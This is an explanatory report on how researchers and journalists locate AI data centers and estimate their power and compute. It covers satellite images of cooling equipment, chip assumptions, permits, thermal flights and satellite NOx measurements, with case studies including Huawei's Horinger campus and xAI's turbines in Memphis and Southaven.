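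Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, which they equate with about 10,000 H100e. They acknowledge that this threshold rests on a single analysis, and they do not say how many larger facilities the classifier found. If it found ten out of ten, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 74 percent (the lower limit of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval), compared with 97 percent if it found 100 out of 100.

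They also give no false positive rate, and false positives could make a wide search impractical. Suppose 1,000 large data centers are among a million other large buildings. A classifier that found all 1,000 but wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others would report 11,000 sites, of which 10,000 would be false positives. Someone would then have to check all 11,000 in sharper images.

The Federation of American Scientists describes automated detection as "primarily conceptual at present". That is a little too cautious, given Clymer's classifier and the SemiAnalysis model that Knuhtsen and colleagues use to check construction, which was trained on hundreds of thousands of satellite images. But SemiAnalysis sells its data to clients, so outsiders cannot easily measure how often its model is wrong.

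Better software may not help with the smallest sites, because their cooling equipment looks ordinary. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes:

| Compute | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
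| 100 H100e | 100 kW | Small air-conditioning units | 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

A 10-megawatt data center can fit on about 2,000 square meters. Only 3 percent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of cooling towers beside a building that small is suspicious. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter shipping container, which is not much longer than one Sentinel-2 pixel.

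### How much of the world's compute Epoch AI has found

Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they are close together, usually within 10 kilometers, and share a hardware owner or operator. Its database covered an estimated 15 percent of the world's AI compute in November 2025 and an estimated 46 percent in December 2026.

Better searching probably explains only part of this rise. Coverage also increases when a site already in the database adds chips, even if the researchers find nothing new. But the world's total compute grew over the same period, so the compute in the database had to grow faster to increase its share.

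Much of the missing compute may be in data centers below 100 megawatts. Ten 90-megawatt sites have as much power as one 900-megawatt campus, but researchers must find and analyse each one separately. They can also miss sites that never appear in news, rumours or existing databases. Most of the database's entries are in the United States. The researchers accept smaller sites in other countries to make coverage more balanced, but in many countries they cannot get permits online.

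Epoch AI discovers most data centers through company announcements, news, social media and other databases, then uses satellite images to locate and analyse them. Much of the compute it has found was therefore public knowledge in some form, though often without an address or a size. A site that nobody had mentioned would be much harder to find, so the 46 percent also doesn't measure how well satellites find secret sites.

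### Heim and Pilz's doubts

In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because it is hard to tell from them how many chips a building holds, what type they are, or how much power the building consumes. The Federation of American Scientists, which summarises their argument, accepts that satellite images cannot show chips, but replies that analysts can still use them to verify construction and visible equipment and to support broad estimates of capacity.

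The two sides are partly answering different questions. Ajman supports the Federation's view on construction, since the images cast doubt on a claim that outsiders could not easily have checked otherwise. The Federation adds that images taken before the roof goes on may show where the rows of racks will stand, which could help estimate the number of chips. The two sides disagree mainly about power, which Epoch AI estimates from cooling equipment.

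The Federation mostly agrees with the sceptics about finding undisclosed sites. Its study says that images are "not well suited for identifying data centers from scratch", because the buildings can be too generic and recent sharp images are expensive. Both of its case studies, Ajman and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, were well-known sites, so neither tested whether images could be used to find an unknown one. The study's author had also worked on Epoch AI's satellite analysis, so the study is less independent support for Epoch AI's methods.

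### Sites that images can miss

Large data centers can lack the most useful visual clue, rows of fans outside. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, uses direct air cooling and has 818,000 H100e, about four times as much as Google's Omaha site. A search for rows of fans alone could therefore miss one of the largest AI data centers in the database. Someone who knows the design can still recognise Amazon's buildings, as the search in Madison County showed. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as operators pack more power into each building. Other companies may put their chillers indoors, which also hides them from satellites.

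Data centers in reused buildings are also hard to find because an operator who installs chips in an existing factory does not need to clear land or build a new roof, which are the easiest changes to see in free images. A large cluster would probably still need extra cooling and power equipment outside, but an investigator would need a reason to buy images of that factory sharp enough to show it. A small cluster might add nothing visible.

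An underground data center has no visible building, but it still has to release heat. Sensors can pick up vibrations from underground equipment, but they have to be near the suspected site, so Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies underwater data centers as another type of site that would be hard to find, which matters most if an operator is hiding from treaty inspectors.

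Analysts sometimes can't get a usable image. Clouds can block the view for long periods in rainy regions, and governments can restrict what satellite companies sell. Under the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, a US law passed in 1996, American companies could not sell images of Israel sharper than 2 meters per pixel until 2020, when regulators changed the limit to 40 centimeters. At 2 meters per pixel, a fan like those in Omaha is less than three pixels wide, so an analyst could find a large building but would struggle to count its fans.

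## Estimating a site's power and computing capacity

A data center has to remove the heat its chips produce, so its cooling equipment limits how much power it can use, and the power limits how many chips it can run. Epoch AI uses this reasoning to estimate compute from the number of cooling fans.

### From fans to megawatts

Two formulas give the power of the computers and of the whole facility:

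- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead
- Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

A cooling unit's capacity is the rate at which it can remove heat, in megawatts. Manufacturers publish this figure, so Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted statistical models to them. The models predict capacity from features an analyst can determine from an image: the type of cooling, the number and diameter of the fans, and the unit's floor space. Air-cooled chillers and cooling towers have separate models.

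The cooling equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting, so its capacity is greater than the IT power. Dividing the capacity by the cooling overhead corrects for this. The overhead must be between 1 and the peak PUE, because the cooling capacity is between the IT power and the power of the whole facility.

PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a facility's total power divided by its IT power. Operators usually report an average over time. Peak PUE is the maximum total power divided by the maximum IT power, and is slightly higher because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence. The 1.4 may be a little low, since the Uptime Institute reports an average PUE of 1.44 for data centers of at least 30 megawatts, but new AI sites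 are probably more efficient than that average.

Peak PUE matters when an estimate of compute starts from a power figure for the whole facility, perhaps from a permit. A 300-megawatt facility has 250 megawatts of IT power if its peak PUE is 1.2, but only 214 if it is 1.4. Peak PUE has no direct effect on an estimate that starts from cooling equipment.

### From megawatts to H100-equivalents

Two more formulas convert IT power into compute:

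- Chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)
- H100e = chip quantity × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Chip power is the rated power of one AI chip, usually listed on its data sheet. The server overhead accounts for the ordinary processors, memory and networking in the same servers. The IT overhead accounts for computing equipment outside those servers, such as storage. Epoch AI sets the IT overhead at 1.14, based on expert advice and Nvidia's reference design for its 72-chip rack, the GB200 NVL72.

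For Nvidia's servers, it calculates the server overhead from data sheets. For other companies' servers, it uses a combined figure of 1.74 for the two overheads, which also comes from the Nvidia rack. A 1,000-watt chip would then account for 1,740 watts of IT power, and 100 megawatts could run about 57,000 such chips. But Google's and Huawei's servers may have quite different proportions of chips to other hardware. Even the chip power can be uncertain. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to an older database of chip clusters, notes that its researchers could not find a power rating for some Chinese chips or for one of Google's.

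The number 1.979 × 10¹⁵ is an Nvidia H100's peak speed in 8-bit operations per second. Nvidia's data sheet gives twice that speed because it assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Epoch AI halves Nvidia's figure because, as far as it knows, developers rarely use sparsity to train leading models. An analyst who halved the H100's speed but not the other chip's would double the estimate.

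Product names can cause another twofold error. A GB200 contains two B200 chips, so "50,000 GB200s" could mean 50,000 chips or 100,000. In Epoch AI's experience, it usually means 50,000 chips.

The hardest step is working out which chips a building contains. Companies sometimes disclose this. When they don't, Epoch AI infers it from estimates of what the owner had recently bought, normally allowing three months between sale and use. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft site that opened by mid-2025 has Nvidia B200s. Images occasionally help. At OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, some later buildings match the earlier ones but have slightly larger chillers. Epoch AI took this as a sign of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, which use a little more power. Rising B300 sales at the time supported this inference.

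### Seven cooling towers in Omaha

One direct test of the cooling model is a building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, which has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From these figures, the model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 15 megawatts per fan.

A permit document gives the towers' capacity as a flow of water, 144,480 gallons per minute. The cooling industry counts three gallons per minute as one "cooling tower ton", which is 15,000 British thermal units (BTU) of heat per hour, or 4,396 watts. The conversion is therefore:

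- 144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons
- 48,160 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 megawatts

The two results differ by less than 1 percent, but the conversion assumes that the water cools by 10 degrees Fahrenheit in the tower. If it cooled by 12 degrees, the same flow would remove 254 megawatts of heat, so the permit is a less exact check than the close match suggests.

The permit also can be used to check only the cooling capacity. Epoch AI's database lists each building's IT power as 79 megawatts, but estimating it from the towers alone, using the formula with a cooling overhead of no more than 1.2, would give at least 175 megawatts, more than twice as much. Spare towers for breakdowns and very hot days could explain part of the gap.

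Omaha also shows how much the choice of chip matters. The first building, which opened in 2024, has an estimated 40,000 H100e. The third, which opened in 2026, has 111,000, and Epoch AI projects 401,000 for a fifth building in 2028. All three figures assume the same 79 megawatts. An analyst who measured power perfectly could still misjudge compute by a factor of ten by assuming the wrong generation of chips.

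### Huawei's Horinger campus

The estimate for Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, required almost every step. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) began by deciding which buildings to count. The campus has three zones (West, South and North) with nearly identical three-story buildings.

The estimate excludes the North zone because it had far fewer cooling towers. In an image from August 18, 2026, one of its buildings had three towers and several small chillers on the roof, and another had no visible cooling equipment. Racks of modern AI chips would need far more cooling, so these buildings were unlikely to contain many. The cooling equipment had not changed for at least six months, which makes it less likely that workers were still installing it.

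Four apparently complete buildings remained, two in the West zone and two in the South. The cooling model estimated their combined IT power at 286 megawatts. Huawei's documents indicate that the campus has "hypernode" servers, designed mainly for training and running large AI models. This supports the idea that the buildings with dense cooling are for AI, although it doesn't show which servers are in which building.

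The next question was whether the buildings were running. Epoch AI's database entry records the evidence for each:

| Building | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (West) | Blurred fans in June 2025, water vapour in March 2026 | Running |
| 4 (South) | Blurred fans and parked cars in May 2026 | Running |
| 5 (South) | Blurred fans in August 2026 | Running |
| 2 (West) | Local government notice of completion in September 2026 | Expected to open in late December 2026 |

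The fans had coloured "ghosts" around them in the satellite image, which suggests they were spinning. Many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a moving object appears in a slightly different place in each. Water vapour above a cooling tower suggests that the tower is removing heat. Both signs are good evidence that the cooling is on, but neither shows how many of the racks are full.

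To allow for empty racks, Epoch AI multiplied the buildings' capacity by about 76 percent, the reported rack occupancy in the Horinger New Area. This lowers the estimate for all four buildings from 286 megawatts to about 217, and gives 170 for the three that are running. The New Area is the wider zone around the campus, so Huawei's own racks could be fuller or emptier.

Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's sales to infer which chips the buildings held, assuming four months between sale and use. Huawei was selling two models when the first building opened, so they assumed that this building had mostly the newer Ascend 910C and some of the older 910B, and that the others had only the 910C. The three running buildings would then have about 105,000 of the 910C and 8,000 of the 910B, with about 1.5 kilowatts of IT power per chip.

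Huawei's disclosures imply that a 910C has about 76% of an H100's performance. The 105,000 chips therefore provide roughly 80,000 H100e, and the 910Bs add little. The database gives the total as 1.60 × 10²⁰ operations per second, and dividing by the H100's 1.979 × 10¹⁵ gives about 81,000 H100e.

As a check, Cottier and Bye compared their count with the 907,000 910Cs they estimate Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. Horinger would have used 11 to 12 percent of them, which is plausible, but the check is weak because a count several times higher would also have been possible. It also relies on the same sales estimates they used to choose the chip types.

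The Abilene campus, which uses Nvidia chips, has about 1,240 H100 equivalents (H100e) per megawatt of IT power, 2.6 times as many as Horinger. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, found the same ratio when they compared Huawei's 910C system with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. Both results probably depend on mostly the same manufacturers' specifications, so they support the assumed efficiency of Huawei's chips but not the number of chips at Horinger.

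### Why the Horinger range is so wide

The 90 percent confidence interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, so its upper limit is almost four times its lower limit. Changing one input at a time gives a rough idea of where the uncertainty comes from:

| Change | Resulting estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 81,000 H100e |
| IT power 1.4 times higher | 113,000 |
| IT power 1.4 times lower | 58,000 |
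| Every rack full | 107,000 |
| Same compute per megawatt as Huawei's Wuhu site | 46,000 |

The factor of 1.4 is Epoch AI's typical margin of error for IT power, meaning that Epoch expects 80 percent of its estimates to be within that factor of the true value. If the errors are lognormally distributed, the equivalent factor for 90 percent of estimates is about 1.54. Uncertainty about power alone would then put Horinger between 53,000 and 125,000 H100e. The top of that range is close to the published upper limit, but the bottom is well above the published lower limit.

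A different mix of chips could lower the estimate further, as it did for the Wuhu site. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* recorded a cut in Wuhu's estimated compute from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, while its power barely changed, from 199 to 197 megawatts. Epoch AI had previously assumed that the site contained only 910Cs, and the revision replaced most of the assumed 910Cs with other chips, including about 84,000 Nvidia H20s, a less powerful chip made for the Chinese market.

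Horinger may not have a similar mixture, but the revision shows that a different assumption about chips can reduce an estimate by almost half. The power estimate is therefore probably the main source of uncertainty above 81,000, and the type of chip is the main source below it. Better images of the fans would improve the power estimate, but only a disclosure or a purchase record is likely to show which chips the site uses.

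Even a range this wide is useful for comparing sites. At 141,000 H100e, Horinger would still have only about an eighth of the estimated compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

### The wrong kind of fan at Fairwater

The cooling model can give a badly wrong estimate when an analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI first applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Its researchers later learned that the fans belonged to air-cooled condensers. A cooling tower evaporates water, so it removes far more heat per fan than a condenser that only blows air over metal.

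Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now gives the first building 369 megawatts of IT power. With a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, the whole facility would need 440 to 520 megawatts, so the original result was roughly three times too high. The entry lists satellite images, company disclosures, filings and chip data as its sources, but not the cooling model.

Epoch AI also published a high estimate in November 2025. *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 gigawatts for four buildings, around a gigawatt each, and described these figures as more speculative than its others. Microsoft has since changed the design of the later buildings, but that doesn't explain why the estimate for the first building has fallen to about half a gigawatt, because that building's cooling equipment already looked complete in September 2025.

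The 1.5-gigawatt estimate was easy to reject because it was so large. A misidentification that raised the estimate by 50 percent would be harder to notice, particularly at a site with no permit or company statement to compare it with.

### Six estimates for Stargate Abilene

More evidence is available for OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene. Epoch AI had six estimates of each building's total facility power, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts. Some came from direct reports of power capacity, and others from the cooling and chip models. The campus's visible substations and gas turbines provide further clues.

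Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists a report by the developer Crusoe, an air permit application with blueprints, and a construction company's description of the two substations. The substations have capacities of 200 megawatts and 1 gigawatt. Their combined 1.2 gigawatts, divided among eight buildings, is 150 megawatts each, assuming that the substations have no spare capacity and that the gas turbines add nothing.

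The chip model works in the opposite direction when the number of chips is known:

- IT power = chip quantity × server power per chip × IT overhead

Epoch AI considers estimates based on the number of chips more trustworthy than the cooling model, but companies rarely disclose that number. Crusoe did for Abilene, where each building has about 50,000 chips and 103 megawatts of IT power. Dividing the power by the number of chips, and then by the IT overhead of 1.14, gives about 1.8 kilowatts of server power per chip, or 130 kilowatts for a rack of 72. This is consistent with the more than 100 kilowatts such a rack normally draws.

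The researchers compared the six values and chose 147 megawatts per building as the most trustworthy and consistent, rather than the middle of the range, about 165 megawatts. The highest estimate was 29 percent above their choice, so an analyst who had only that estimate would have overstated the size of the campus.

A later statement from Oracle, which owns the chips, supports the choice. In September 2026, Oracle said that six of the eight buildings represented 618 megawatts. That is 103 megawatts of IT power per building, or 144 megawatts including overhead at a peak PUE of 1.4. In October, Epoch AI lowered its projection of the campus's IT power by only 2 percent, from 843 to 824 megawatts. Oracle's statement is not entirely new evidence, however, because Crusoe had already reported 103 megawatts per building, and both companies may have taken the figure from the same plans.

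The buildings' start dates were harder to estimate than their size. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that the researchers had expected the campus to reach 600 megawatts of facility power, or four buildings, on April 1, 2026. On April 22, Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were operational. The researchers took this to mean the IT power of two buildings, or about 300 megawatts of facility power, and moved their estimate for the other two to late May. The third and fourth buildings had looked complete in an image from March 24, although fewer cars were parked there than at the first two.

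### How accurate the estimates are

The cooling model is unavoidably imprecise because the same cooling unit can remove different amounts of heat depending on how its operator runs it. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the true capacity could be as little as half or as much as twice what the model predicts. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice, at least when it has identified the equipment correctly.

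The model's estimates were almost exact in the two cases where the researchers learned the true cooling capacity. In other cases, they compared the model with a different estimate, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips. The model's results were 77 to 118 percent of these reference values.

That range may overstate the model's accuracy at a new site. The researchers reduced the largest error by tuning the model, partly on the same reference data, so the range partly reflects how well the model fits data used to tune it. A fairer test would use sites that played no part in the tuning.

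The factor of 1.4 is a better guide to the accuracy of a new estimate. If Epoch AI reports 100 megawatts of IT power, the true value should be between about 71 and 140 megawatts in four cases out of five. This accuracy answers much of Heim and Pilz's doubt about estimating power from satellite images, but they were right that images reveal little about the type of chip.

The range was wider at xAI's original Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, where the Federation of American Scientists reports cooling-based estimates of roughly 200 to 500 megawatts. The published capacity of 300 megawatts falls within that range, and the Federation describes the estimates as "in line with" it, but any published figure from 200 to 500 megawatts would also have fit.

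The site's substations allowed a more precise estimate. The local utility had said that one planned substation would supply 150 megawatts, and images showed another of about the same size. The Federation inferred that the second would also supply about 150 megawatts, which agreed with the utility's plans. This was not a blind test, because the utility had already announced those plans. The comparison also requires at least one nearby substation of known capacity.

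Analysts can also misidentify what a building is used for or which chips it holds. In April 2026, Epoch AI cut its projection for Meta's Prometheus data center from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e. An industry expert familiar with the project had told its researchers that one building they had counted was not for AI, and that five others were not the ones in which Meta had installed 129,000 H100s. Measuring those buildings' cooling equipment correctly would not have revealed the mistake.

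## Permits, heat and emissions

Analysts can estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment only after the builder has installed it. Local paperwork often appears earlier, because a company usually has to seek approval for its land use, water, electricity and emissions. Once the site opens, its heat and exhaust can show whether it is running.

### What builders have to file

| Filing | What it can give an investigator |
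|---|---|
| Building permit or site plan | Address, number and size of buildings, contractor |
| Water permit | Water use or discharge, planned earthworks |
| Air permit | Number and rating of generators or turbines, address, owner |
| Tax agreement | The company's legal name, promised investment |
| Grid connection request | Megawatts, substation, expected date |

Epoch AI has used a tax agreement for Crusoe's Goodnight data center and MISO's announcements of new electricity demand. MISO runs the grid in much of the central United States. Land records can also reveal plans. DCD's *US considering 35 data center-related developments on public land, land records say* reports that 17 of the 35 developments are proposed campuses.

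A missing permit is weak evidence that nobody is building, because some sites leave less paperwork and construction can begin before permits are issued. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sought no tax incentives for its first data center in Memphis, Tennessee, so the project avoided the review that incentives would have triggered, according to ProPublica. xAI now belongs to SpaceX and is also called SpaceXAI. Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges* (2026) reports that state regulators accuse an xAI subsidiary of starting construction in Southaven without water permits, and that the company says it is cooperating. It could face $6.1 million in fines, according to *SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines* (2026).

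### Reading a generator permit

Air permits are especially useful because nearly all data centers have backup diesel generators, and diesel exhaust is regulated. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* lists state environmental permits among its most common sources. Virginia publishes the air permits it issues. According to Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom*, the state had permitted more than 10,500 data center generators by the end of 2025, with a combined capacity of 27 gigawatts. That averages about 2.6 megawatts per generator.

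Suppose a permit lists 100 generators of 2.5 megawatts each, for a total of 250 megawatts. If a fifth are spares, the facility's peak load is about 200 megawatts. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the IT equipment could use about 167 megawatts, so an analyst who counted all 250 megawatts as IT power would overstate it by half. The permit may also cover generators for buildings that the company never builds.

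Generator capacity can understate the load too. Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, increasingly so at the largest AI sites. One possible reason is that an operator can pause model training during a power cut, whereas a bank's servers have to keep running.

A permit's pollution limit is a poor guide to a data center's size. Oregon data centers run their generators for only about 12 hours a year for maintenance, and the permits' limits cover that use rather than a long power cut. A reporter therefore built a database of every data center generator in one region and added up their power ratings, as OPB's *How we reported the story about emissions from data center generators* (2026) explains.

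Business Insider has done similar work nationally. It requested data centers' generator permits from all 50 states and Washington, DC, then used them to identify locations and owners and estimate power use. It published its first map in 2025. According to its *US Data Center Power Use Set to Jump 50%* (2026), the data centers permitted through 2025 would use 224.3 to 358.8 terawatt-hours a year if they all opened. The 50 percent increase in the title implies a range of about 150 to 239 terawatt-hours for the previous year's edition.

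The newer range is equivalent to a constant 26 to 41 gigawatts. It covers all data centers, not just those for AI, including some that may never open. Business Insider also found at least 20 permits for power plants dedicated to data centers. These plants matter more for emissions because they can run all year.

### From a shell company to an owner

Developers often file under an unfamiliar company name. Meta, for example, has used Wildcat LLC, according to Cleanview. An investigator can usually start from the address, which a building or air permit must include. The land deed for that address names the buyer. The state's company register may then list the buyer's managers and mailing address, which the investigator can search for in other filings. Many registers list only an agent who accepts legal papers. One agent can serve thousands of companies, so a shared agent is weak evidence of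 a shared owner, much weaker than a shared manager.

xAI's power plant in Southaven, just across the state line from Memphis, shows how two records can work together. The plant's air permit names MZX Tech LLC, so a search for "xAI" could miss it. NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed by a civil rights group that is suing over the plant, cites a deed showing that MZX Tech acquired the land in July 2025. It also cites a letter of July 25 in which an xAI vice president told the state regulator about plans for "our property in DeSoto County". The deed connects MZX Tech to the land and the letter connects xAI to it.

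Signatures can provide further clues. A notary from Santa Clara County, California, verified MZX Tech's signature on the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026). The county is in Silicon Valley, which would suggest that a technology company was involved but would not identify it.

Contractors and consultants may reveal a connection the owner has not mentioned. A construction company has discussed its work on Meta's Hyperion data center, according to Epoch AI. In Memphis, the chamber of commerce introduced Shannon Lynn at a public webinar only as an expert on environmental compliance, but Wittenberg (2025), in *‘How come I can’t breathe?’*, reports that Lynn was the consultant listed on xAI's permit application.

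Electricity requests can also reveal projects covered by confidentiality agreements. The heads of Memphis's utility and chamber of commerce had signed such agreements with xAI, but the company wanted 150 megawatts, and any request above 100 megawatts needed approval from the board of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company.

Finding the owner often does not identify the tenant. An air permit covers the generators, whose emissions do not depend on which AI company rents the chips. Several tenants can share a building, and their contracts with the owner are usually private. A press release or court filing is more likely to name them than a permit is.

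### Thirty-five turbines in Memphis

The Greater Memphis Chamber announced xAI's first data center, later called Colossus 1, in June 2024. The chamber's president refused to identify the location, citing "global security concerns", and some city council members had learned of the project only that day or the day before, according to NPR (2024).

Residents soon noticed gas turbines at the site, a former oven factory. On August 1, the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a legal advocacy group, asked the county health department for any air permits and learned there were none. The department's director later said her office found out about the turbines from SELC's request. The chamber's president maintained that the department had been involved "from day one".

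Officials initially suggested that there were 18 turbines. In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit for 15. Then SELC arranged a flight over the site, and photographs from March 31 showed 35 turbines.

In spring 2025, xAI had permits for none of the 35 turbines, according to Wittenberg's reporting and the dated timeline in the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. This contradicts the Federation of American Scientists, which writes that xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024 and that the other turbines clearly violated them. The figure of 15 came from a pending application for permanent turbines, only seven of which were already on site.

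Memphis's mayor said that only 15 of the 35 turbines were running and that the rest were backups. Ordinary photographs could not show which turbines were running, so SELC arranged another flight in late April with thermal cameras, which record infrared radiation from hot surfaces. The images showed 33 turbines giving off significant heat. The flight captured only one moment, but at that moment more than twice as many turbines were running as the mayor had said.

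xAI's consultant said that temporary turbines could stay for up to 364 days without a permit. The health department had also said that it lacked authority over mobile turbines and that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) agreed. Former EPA officials disputed this, and in November 2024 the agency itself had told the county that it would review the question more formally. SELC argued that the exemption was for much smaller machines, such as generators for road-building equipment.

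The health department approved the 15 turbines on July 2, 2025. SELC had already threatened to sue on the NAACP's behalf, and says xAI removed all the unpermitted turbines after the threat. A satellite image from October showed 12 turbines, which was within the limit, and the Federation took this as a sign that xAI was complying. But an image cannot show whether the required pollution controls were working.

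In January 2026, the EPA stated that it had historically regulated even portable turbines as stationary sources, which need permits, according to the NAACP.

### Sixty-nine turbines in Southaven

Meanwhile, xAI had begun using the same approach in Mississippi to power its second data center, Colossus 2. On July 29, 2025, four days after the company's letter about its plans, the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality replied that the turbines needed no permit. It considered them "mobile" because they would remain on trailers, and temporary because each would stay for less than a year.

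Noise was the first public sign that the turbines were running. Neighbours began complaining about it in November 2025, according to SELC. In late January 2026, the news organisation Floodlight flew a drone with a thermal camera over the plant and found 15 of 27 unpermitted turbines operating. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that state officials said the EPA's new statement had not changed the exemption under Mississippi's rules.

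In March, the state issued a permit for 41 permanent turbines at the site. The NAACP had objected in its *Comment on Draft Clean Air Act Prevention of Significant Deterioration Construction Permit* that the draft did not disclose the 27 turbines already there. Someone relying on that draft could have concluded that the site was idle and the power plant had yet to be built.

xAI kept adding temporary turbines. Mississippi Today's *xAI now has 46 gas turbines without air permits* reports that the company told the regulator in early May about 19 that had arrived since March 25. The regulator said that xAI had no duty to report them at all. In July, Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, reported a new total from the regulator's emails, although the emails concerned turbines that xAI had installed, which is not proof that all 59 were running.

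On July 30, the regulator published an inventory giving the date on which each turbine was added. It is possible to check the earlier counts against those dates:

| Date | Count reported for about that time | Count from the July inventory |
|---|---|---|
| End of August 2025 | 18, from consultants' updates | 18 |
| April 14, 2026 | 33, from aerial photographs | 37 |
| May 2, 2026 | 46, from the regulator | 51 |
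| July 14, 2026 | 59, from the regulator's emails | 67 |

The emails may have been several weeks old, since the inventory lists 60 turbines in mid-June. Even so, if the inventory is right, all three 2026 counts were too low. xAI supplied the inventory's details, so the most complete list came from the operator rather than outside observers.

The inventory reached 69 turbines by July 15. In the accompanying agreement, xAI promised to add no more and to retire them on a schedule, the last by July 14, 2027. The regulator agreed that the company had not violated Mississippi's air permit rules. It also let 13 turbines run past their original one-year limit because the permanent turbines were late (Rozier, 2026, *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*).

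The NAACP sued under the Clean Air Act in April 2026, and the US Department of Justice sided with xAI. On October 20, the court rejected the department's attempt to end the case, and ten days later it rejected xAI's motion to dismiss, according to Earthjustice, a group representing the NAACP. Neither ruling decided whether the turbines were illegal under federal law, and that question remains open. In November, the state's permit board upheld the permit for the 41 permanent turbines (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

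### Measuring exhaust from orbit

Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog. Satellites can detect one of these gases, nitrogen dioxide, by the sunlight it absorbs. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) measured the Southaven plant's pollution this way in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, using NASA's TEMPO instrument (unrelated to the building study of the same name). TEMPO observes the contiguous United States hourly, but its pixels measure 2 by 4.5 kilometers, which is too large to distinguish one turbine from another.

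Average nitrogen dioxide within 10 kilometers of the plant was 50 percent higher in April to July 2026 than in the same months of 2025, before the turbines ran. The peak moved from northeast of the site to immediately north of it, in line with the average wind. Wind speeds were only about 15 percent lower, too small a change to explain the increase. A TVA power plant 1.5 kilometers away was also an unlikely cause, because sensors in its smokestacks recorded only about 20 kilograms of NOx an hour.

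To estimate the emissions, the researchers took five steps:

1. They discarded cloudy images and those with winds below 3 meters per second.
2. They rotated the remaining images so that the wind always blew in the same direction, and averaged them over two weeks. This made the plume stand out from random variation.
3. They subtracted a background image, made in the same way from data for December 2024 to June 2025. This removed most of the pollution from Memphis.
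4. They added up the nitrogen dioxide along lines across the plume and multiplied by the wind speed, which gives the mass passing each line per second. They then multiplied by 1.38 to include the other nitrogen oxides.
5. They multiplied by 1.78, because the method had underestimated emissions by that factor at seven power plants with smokestack sensors.

A plume was first detected in December 2025, at 530 kilograms of NOx an hour (standard error 220). Emissions peaked at about 1,250 kilograms an hour in August 2026 and averaged 870 (standard error 165) after February.

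The permit for the 41 permanent turbines implies NOx emissions of about 47 kilograms an hour. The measured average was about 19 times higher, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 11 to 26. The permit covers different turbines, all with equipment that removes most of the NOx, so this ratio does not show that xAI exceeded a permit limit 19-fold. Only 14 of the 69 temporary turbines had such equipment.

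The satellite figure is also higher than the plaintiffs' estimate. Their engineer calculated that the 33 turbines counted in April could emit up to 2,508 tons of NOx a year, or about 260 kilograms an hour. The plant then grew, and adjusting for the average capacity of turbines without NOx controls raises that maximum to roughly 460 kilograms an hour, about half of what Gauld and colleagues measured. The turbines may have emitted more NOx than the engineer assumed, or a correction based on remote power plants may be too large for a site beside a city. Testing the uncontrolled turbines' exhaust would help settle this, but the state's agreement with xAI requires tests only of the 14 cleaner ones.

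The most important result for finding undisclosed compute may be that TEMPO could have missed this data center. If xAI had built the permanent plant on time and it had met its emissions limits, it could have powered the data center without a detectable plume. Gauld and colleagues say their method could not have detected emissions of 47 kilograms an hour. Even the temporary turbines went undetected at first. All 18 of the original turbines were supplying the data center by November 2025, a month before the first detection.

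NOx emissions are also a poor measure of how much power a plant generates. According to Wittenberg, some of the turbine models in Memphis emitted NOx at up to 25 parts per million, while xAI promised 2 parts per million from turbines with pollution controls. Two plants producing the same amount of electricity could therefore differ more than tenfold in their NOx emissions.

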